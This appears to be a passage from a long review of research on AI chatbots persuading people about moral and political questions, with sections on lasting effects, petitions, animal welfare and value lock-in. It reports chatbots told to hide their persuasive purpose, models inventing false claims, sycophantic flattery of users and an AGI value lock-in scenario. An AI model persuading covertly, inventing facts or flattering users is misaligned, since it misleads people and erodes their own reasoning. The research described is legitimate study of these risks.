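Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

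Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters who had a strong incentive to win. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, so it seems to have won mainly by saying more.

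How long such effects last depends on when researchers look.

| Experiment | Effect at once | Effect later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, arguing for strictness | 1.25 points on a 9-point scale | 1.52 points | 2 weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, arguing for leniency | 0.47 points on a 9-point scale | 0.47 points | 2 weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, rules | 0.83 standardised units | 0.60 units | 2 weeks |
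| Lyu and colleagues, consequences | 0.84 standardised units | 0.68 units | 2 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), politics | Taken as 100% | 36% to 42% | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), politics | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |

The figures for Teng and colleagues allow for changes in the control condition, while those for Lyu and colleagues are changes from people's first answers. Changes in moral views may last longer than changes in opinions about policy. But both moral studies stopped after two weeks, when most of a political effect might also have remained, so it is too early to call their results lasting. The effect of human persuaders also faded, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4 over the same five to ten months, and the later figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

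### From opinions to conduct

Campaigners against a practice need people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, including one from Compassion in World Farming to end the suffering of mother pigs. Signing required a name and email address. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

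The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Of eight strategies, providing facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinion and the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Getting existing supporters to act could suit animal campaigners, because many people say they care about farm animals but do little about it.

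Chatbots can also raise money. In the contest with human persuaders, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

Giving up meat requires a choice at every meal, unlike signing a petition. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* reports that 101 people were less committed to eating meat after a brief conversation with GPT-4o. They were also less inclined to think it necessary or natural, but no less inclined to think it normal or nice. The study measured attitudes, not purchases. Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, tested arguments on simulated people, so their study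 has no data on what real people eat either.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that tracked what people bought or ate after an AI argued with them about the ethics of meat. The nearest evidence, from health research, is discouraging. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, studied parents whose children could have the HPV vaccine (1,297 parents, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial*, 2026). Talking to a chatbot strengthened parents' intention to vaccinate for at least 15 days. By 45 days only ordinary public health materials still had an effect, and neither the chatbot nor the materials led more parents to report a vaccination. In a seven-week diet trial with 81 people, Li (2025), in *When LLMs Can’t Help*, found no consistent benefit from adding a language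 model to a simpler chatbot.

A trial of a chatbot's effect on meat-eating would not be hard to design. Researchers have already used restaurant receipts to measure the effect of an ethics class on students' meals, and they could use the same method for a chatbot.

### When is it moral deliberation?

Moral deliberation means weighing reasons about what is right in a way that could change one's mind. A conversation with an AI might count as moral deliberation if the reasons given are true, the person knows what the AI is trying to do, the conversation allows arguments from both sides, and the person can defend the resulting view later. Human campaigns often fail to meet these conditions too. For example, the committee against the slave trade printed its plan of the slave ship *Brookes* without the planters' case beside it.

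The record on truth is mixed, and listeners can't be relied on to tell true claims from false ones. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. But invented facts added nothing to persuasion, so a campaigner who insisted on accuracy would probably lose little. Fact-checking also covers only part of a moral argument, since a chatbot can describe a pig farm accurately without saying why a pig's suffering matters.

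Several of these experiments clearly fail on disclosure. The chatbot that discussed moral ratings and the ones that asked for signatures had instructions to hide their purpose. Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't reveal its purpose, and it doesn't seem to weaken persuasion much. Even a warning may not protect them. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had told them about the bias.

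Openness to both sides is harder to judge from a single conversation. A one-sided chatbot could have a place in someone's deliberation if they also heard the opposing case, just as a barrister can argue one side in a trial that hears both. Participants in the moral experiments did not hear the opposing case. The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study argued from one principle through all 20 dilemmas.

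None of the main experiments tested whether people could defend their new views. Participants gave a rating, a judgement or a signature. The persistence of a view is poor evidence that people can defend it, since they can remember a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. In a better follow-up, participants would explain their view, answer the best objection to it and apply it to a case they had not discussed.

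### The case for a Socratic partner

Some philosophers want AI to help people reason without telling them what to conclude. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed one such tool, a "Socratic assistant" that would ask users for their reasons, check their facts and point out contradictions. A machine can do this at any hour, for as long as the user wants, and can draw on more knowledge than most friends have. People may also be less defensive with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people distrust moral persuasion when they suspect a hidden agenda, and tend to see machines as having none.

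That last advantage is also a danger, because whoever writes the instructions may have an agenda. Teng and colleagues' chatbot asked people for their reasons, restated them fairly and ended each reply with a question, much as a Socratic partner should, but it was also steering them towards a hidden target.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a more honest version of AI persuasion. Participants were told they were talking to an AI. In one condition it interviewed them about their own views to encourage reflection, and in another it placed them in a story in which they were refugees. Among 554 people in Britain, the interview raised willingness to support refugees by 2.9 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the story by 9.7. In Kenya the figures were 5.5 and 12.6. The interview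 did not significantly change support for refugee policies in either country.

The story is the better choice for increasing support for refugees. But the interview's small effect doesn't mean it failed as an aid to deliberation, because a partner that only helps people examine their reasons should leave many of them with the same opinions.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges the direction of opinion change by comparing it with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before answering again. Another 4,088 Americans discussed the same 65 proposals with a chatbot that had no instruction to persuade them. On average, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the citizens in the polls. This is encouraging about chatbots that haven't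 been told to take a side, although about half the proposals were about chatbots themselves.

Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Citizens in a poll have to listen to people who disagree with them, which a private chat doesn't require. AI could help introduce missing views in group discussions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions (2025)* tested a program that monitored a small group's discussion and added arguments nobody had raised. The program broadened the discussion even when participants knew it was an AI.

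### Flattery

Hewitt and colleagues suggest another possible reason why the chatbots did not bring people together, though they did not test it. Models often give users the answers they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues documented it in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to training on people's ratings of answers, since people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

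Flattery from AI models affects people's moral judgement. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

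The persuasion experiments may be a poor guide to everyday use, because researchers changed people's opinions with chatbots they had told to disagree. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether it is all right to eat meat may reveal which answer they hope for, and the chatbot may give it to them. That conversation is no more open to both sides than one with a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade, and the user is even less likely to object.

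### Who would hold the tool?

Animal charities and meat companies could both use persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways such chatbots could favour the already powerful. Rich organisations could afford the best models and more conversations. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. They could, for example, prevent a charity from using a model to argue that slaughter is wrong, or a farmers' group from using one to defend cages.

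Other evidence suggests that control will be looser. The small model that matched a leading commercial one after special training can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could avoid the big companies' rules. This would help grassroots campaigners, who have often had less money than the industries they opposed, but also dishonest campaigners just as much. Ahnert and colleagues acknowledge that methods for encouraging people to eat less meat could equally serve misinformation or exploitative selling.

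If both sides use equally good chatbots, the number of people each side reaches may matter more than how persuasive its chatbot is. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take part. If a campaign persuaded 1% of a country's adults to have a conversation of that length, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion among all adults would shift by about 0.13 points. After several months, that shift would fall to 0.02 points if the effect faded as it did in the experiment. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day would not have to recruit anyone.

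Heavy use of such chatbots could also make public opinion harder to judge. Parliament could learn something about public opinion from the petitions against the slave trade, because campaigners had to work hard to collect signatures and people had to care enough to sign. A chatbot that hides its purpose can raise the signing rate by nearly 20 percentage points in about seven minutes. Legislators who know this may take petitions less seriously, including those from people who have thought hard about the question.

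## Whether AI could stop moral opinion from changing

The effect of a single conversation with a chatbot may largely fade within months, but opinion on some moral questions has changed lastingly within one lifetime. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was not wrong at all rose from about 12% in 1973 to about 58% in 2018 (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021, *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*). If AI interfered with the processes behind such shifts, it could entrench present opinion.

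### How opinion normally changes

Public opinion changes in two ways. People revise their views, and younger cohorts (groups of people born at about the same time) replace older ones. Cohort replacement can move opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that newcomers replace 2% of adults each year, and that support for some view is 30 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replace. Support then rises each year by

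0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points

At that rate it would take about 33 years to go from 30% to 50%.

Researchers measure how often people revise their views with panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions from an American survey in which three groups of people were interviewed three times each, about two years apart. If people make lasting changes, their first answer should be closer to their second than to their third, whereas it should be equally close to both if they only waver around a fixed view. Of 536 sets of answers, 71% fitted fixed views better, 16% fitted lasting change better and the rest were inconclusive. Answers pointed to lasting change in all three groups on only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper,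 having a gun at home and going to bars.

Each group took part for only four years, which is a short time to detect changes of mind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels and found that adults do keep changing. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that those changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. It examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. For the median question, changes during the survey accounted for 9.4% of the variation in people's answers, excluding random fluctuation. The rest came from differences that already existed when the survey began.

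A small shift by everyone can move the average a long way, so that figure does not measure how much of a national trend comes from people changing their minds. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) directly compared two sources of change, differences between cohorts and changes within them, using 283 measures of Americans' attitudes, behaviour and identity between 1972 and 2018. The differences between cohorts were larger for 69% of the measures.

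Acceptance of same-sex relationships is an important exception. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that changes within cohorts accounted for 58% of the rise and cohort replacement for 37%, though the balance between the two shifted over time. Their method does not assign the small remainder to either.

| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
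| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Before 1991, younger and more tolerant people were already replacing older ones, but existing cohorts became less tolerant, which cancelled the effect. After 2002, changes within cohorts moved opinion about two and a half times as far as replacement did. In Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), 28% of those who supported same-sex marriage said they had changed their minds. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, agree that opinion moved too fast for replacement to be the only cause.

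Generational replacement therefore seems to change opinion slowly on many questions, while rapid change requires many people to revise their views. AI could obstruct the slow change by making each generation more like the last, and the rapid change by keeping people away from anything that might change their minds.

### Cheaper ways to shut out the world

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI could do both. In a 2025 essay he sets aside the worst outcomes by assuming that neither AI nor a small group of people seizes power, and that governments share the new wealth so widely that nobody needs a job.

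Even then, he expects the outside world to become more frightening. AI could produce media so quickly that cultural fashions would change much faster than they do now, and it could make manipulation cheap enough that everyone would be worth targeting. Parents who wanted to shield their children would often be right about the danger.

Withdrawing from mainstream culture would also become easier. Parents who do this now have to vet books and films, find their own teaching materials and live near families who agree with them. Their children may struggle to find work. AI could write thousands of novels that reflect the parents' values and are as gripping as any bestseller. It could teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody had to earn a living, a narrow education would disadvantage the child much less.

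Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic and expect that anyone who reflected carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He thinks this is true of his friends but not of most people, who would keep a belief central to their identity even if they knew that better information would change it. If an AI told a devout Christian that Christianity was unfounded, he expects the Christian would stop using it, perhaps switching to a competing AI that would disagree with the first. The research on flattery makes this more plausible, since people trust a model more when it takes their side.

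Shlegeris thinks this is possible but is not confident that it will happen. The panel studies suggest that isolating adults would often make little difference, because most keep their views anyway. Isolating children would matter more, since cohorts differ partly because young people meet ideas their parents did not teach them. The Amish already keep a large majority of their children in the community without AI, but they give up a good deal of schooling and many careers to do it. More groups might follow them if AI meant they no longer had to give these up.

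A closed community could protect its members' opinions but still be unable to protect a practice. Brazil enforced its ban on slave imports in 1850 because of British coercion, whether or not slave owners had changed their minds. Outsiders could similarly ban a practice that a closed community still defended, if they had enough votes. Shlegeris thinks they might not have enough. Societies may decide to give the vote only to people who were alive when AI transformed the world, because otherwise power would go to whoever created the most descendants. If medicine also let those first voters live for centuries, the closed communities among them could remain an important voting bloc for just as long.

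Isolation can also help a new moral view survive. Eighteenth-century Quakers ran their own meetings, expelled members who married outsiders, and forbade one another to deal in slaves while most of Britain did nothing about the slave trade. But they also traded with their neighbours and printed pamphlets for them. A community with perfect filters could preserve an unusual conviction for ever without persuading anyone else, and its neighbours might have filters that block its arguments.

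### Feedback between models and their users

Even people who never join a closed community might hear their own opinions repeated back by language models. Companies train these models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. Users then absorb some of what they read in the models' answers, and companies train the next models on what those users write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could reduce the range of opinion and eventually entrench false beliefs.

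Their mathematical model has one AI and *n* users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps receiving new but imperfect evidence. At every step, the users tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their answers and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they said earlier, so they count their own opinions twice.

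Let *a* be how much weight the AI gives each user's stated confidence, and *b* how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The group fails to reach the truth if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

Each time recycled confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by the left-hand side. If that product is below 1, the recycled confidence dies away and new evidence gradually corrects everyone's mistakes. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows until it outweighs the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of an answer that depends mostly on what people believed at the start. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, well above the threshold.

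Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they acknowledge that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which matters a great deal for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, *a* equals 1/*n* and the condition becomes *b* > 1, which means users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Many people might do that for a question about chemistry, but it is less clear that they would for a moral question.

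The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority that summarised everyone's opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted this authority and updated their views. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for the young, their views ended up close together near one extreme. The set-up makes agreement likely, because the simulated people had no friends, experiences or other sources that could have kept their views different.

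The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages and measured how closely related they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Diversity on these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, the results on all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

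Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. The measure is also based on what people write to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. If one student asks for help with five essays on abortion and another asks about five subjects, the first student's messages look less diverse, even if neither student changes their mind.

The mechanism could still matter if people came to rely on AI for moral advice. A chatbot trained on what Britons wrote in the mid-eighteenth century would probably have described slavery as wrong but a fact of life. The first campaigners against slavery would then have had to compete with a trusted source of advice that kept repeating the common opinion. But modern chatbots do more than repeat what most people think, because their makers also train them to follow chosen principles. Present opinion could therefore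 persist because a company wrote it into those principles, even without feedback from users.

### Laws with AI enforcers

Entrenchment could go furthest if AI carried out decisions as well as giving advice. Value lock-in is entrenchment so strong that a set of values persists indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes how a government might achieve it with AGI:

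1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control over enforcement, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted from their goals.

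MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. A single world power could do all this most easily, but a country could also do it within its own borders, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way.

Earlier laws were much easier to evade or reverse. Magistrates refused to convict master sweeps, Norway repealed its whaling ban within twenty years, and Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies eight years after France abolished it. Reliable AI enforcers would have saved many climbing boys, and they could have kept the French abolition in force. But they could also have enforced the slave laws that came before it. Whether such enforcers are desirable depends on whether the values they would protect are good enough to keep.

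AGI could also weaken cohort replacement. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that the same may be true of moral progress. If technology let people live indefinitely, those in power could keep both their positions and their values. Opinion could still change if new people kept arriving and had an equal say. But most new minds may be AIs, and their makers could choose what they value. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. If the newcomers held the same views as everyone else, the 30-point difference in the earlier example would disappear and replacement would no longer shift opinion each year.

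People might even make their own moral opinions permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses future technology to become unable to doubt, and communities that pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever they currently condemn.

A government could end up ruling forever without having planned to. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks even well-meaning leaders would be strongly tempted to do this, since they might see it as reckless to leave open the possibility of a later fascist takeover.

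Forethought presents these developments as reasonably likely this century, but not certain. They depend on AGI that reliably keeps its goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and on someone powerful enough to stop rivals from interfering. If both conditions held, the effect on animals would depend on when values were fixed. Values fixed today would probably permit factory farming. Values fixed just after cheap cultivated meat had replaced it might contain no objection to using animals in some new way, and the loss that Fai feared from a missed chance for moral progress would then be permanent.

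### Faster change and the long reflection

AI may do more to unsettle moral opinion than to preserve it, at least for a while. Shlegeris's own argument begins with faster cultural change. Contraception helped transform sexual morality, and if AI leads to many such inventions in a few years, people will face new moral questions before they have settled old ones. MacAskill expects technology to stop causing upheaval only once there is little left to invent.

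Chatbots also bring arguments to people who would never attend a philosophy class, and experiments show that these arguments can change opinions. Companies could encourage this without telling users what to conclude. According to a summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill wants AI to have a general concern for others instead of promoting one moral view, and thinks developers could train it to help users reflect on their values.

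The most ambitious hope is for what philosophers call the long reflection. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, suggest that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out what is valuable, before doing anything irreversible such as settling other star systems. This might take centuries, although AI could speed up the thinking. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years, from different starting points.

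A long reflection would need some entrenchment. Somebody would have to prevent any country or company from making an irreversible choice while everyone else was still thinking, and the power to do this could become permanent. MacAskill accepts that a society may have to fix a few rules, such as freedom of speech, to keep its other values open to change.

He and Moorhouse also doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same conclusions. People with different moral views now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology had supplied plenty of both, people would have to decide what to use them for, and might disagree. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have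 done little moral reflection so far, and those who agree now may come to disagree widely as they reflect more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also take little reassurance from past moral progress. People who grew up with modern values tend to see the history that led to them as progress. Many victims of past wrongs also campaigned for themselves, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do. This disadvantage is not always decisive. Climbing boys and whales did not organise campaigns, but both eventually gained legal protection because other people spoke for them.

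These doubts matter less for animals than for the future as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree on nearly everything needed for a future close to the best possible one. People could disagree about much of that and still agree that factory farming is wrong, just as opponents of slavery agreed on little else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that groups with different values could reach a good future by bargaining. For instance, someone who cares deeply about animals might give up something else in return for an end to cages.

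Reflection could have value even without agreement, because it keeps options open while people are unsure. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in an interview that, even as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society in which people live alongside advanced AI would look like.

### The March 2026 debate about animals

Animal advocates and people who work on AI risk debated many of these questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible. During its *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, from 23 to 29 March 2026, the forum asked users to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals."

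Slightly more voters disagreed than agreed. Rouk, who commented on the final result, saw one cluster of votes around "mostly disagree" and another around "slightly agree", with very few around "mostly agree". The voters chose to take part and many were already committed to helping animals, so their votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

The votes are also hard to compare. *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), the week's discussion thread, left voters to decide what "AGI" and "goes well" meant. One voter, MaxRa, took "goes well for humans" to include the further refinement of human values, which makes the statement much easier to accept. Michael Dickens thought there was about a 70% chance that AGI would go well for animals, and wondered whether to vote in the exact middle because the poll defined "probably" as 70%. Jim Buhler voted for 0% agreement but didn't believe things would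 go badly. He thought nobody had good reason to believe either answer.

Several of those who leaned towards agreement expected moral opinion to improve. Erich Grunewald argued that people already have kinder values towards animals than they used to, but that cheap factory farming has outweighed the improvement. He expected technology eventually to make it cheaper to treat animals kindly, and thought an AGI that shared human values could give wise advice and help to improve those values. Another voter, OscarD, argued that what people ultimately value will matter more once intelligence is almost free, and that more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. That may be true, but most people who buy factory-farmed meat do not want animals to suffer either, and put up with the suffering because they want meat.

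On the other side, Elif Özdemir argued that greater intelligence does not remove moral blind spots, citing humanity's treatment of animals. She feared that AI would make present attitudes permanent, and suggested that if the Industrial Revolution had begun in a society that cared about animals, it might have spared trillions of them. Peter Wildeford, who voted near the middle, worried that developers would train AGI to imitate the human values of 2025. He thought the fate of animals would then depend on how human morality developed, though he also expected rapid growth to push society away from factory farming.

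Tristan Katz thought much depends on who makes the decisions. If people still make them and AGI helps them choose better, he expected much faster progress for animals, including wild ones. If AGI makes the decisions, it might reason from human values, remove their inconsistencies and come to care more about animals, or it might lock in the values people hold now. He thought AGI would probably take over the decisions and that the last two outcomes were about equally likely. He put his agreement with the statement at 20% and called AGI a terrible gamble, since people might gradually come to care more about animals without it.

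Some participants hoped to improve the odds by writing concern for animals into AI systems now. Anthropic had added the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings to the constitution that guides its Claude models, and a newer Claude model did much better than its predecessor on a test of harm to animals. Aidan Kankyoku thought the addition might have had a substantial effect, although the two models may also differ in other ways. Another participant warned that even sympathetic values could become a problem if developers fixed them too early. Researchers are still working out which invertebrates can suffer, so an AI that permanently adopted the animal welfare standards of 2025 might protect pigs and hens while ignoring far larger numbers of insects.
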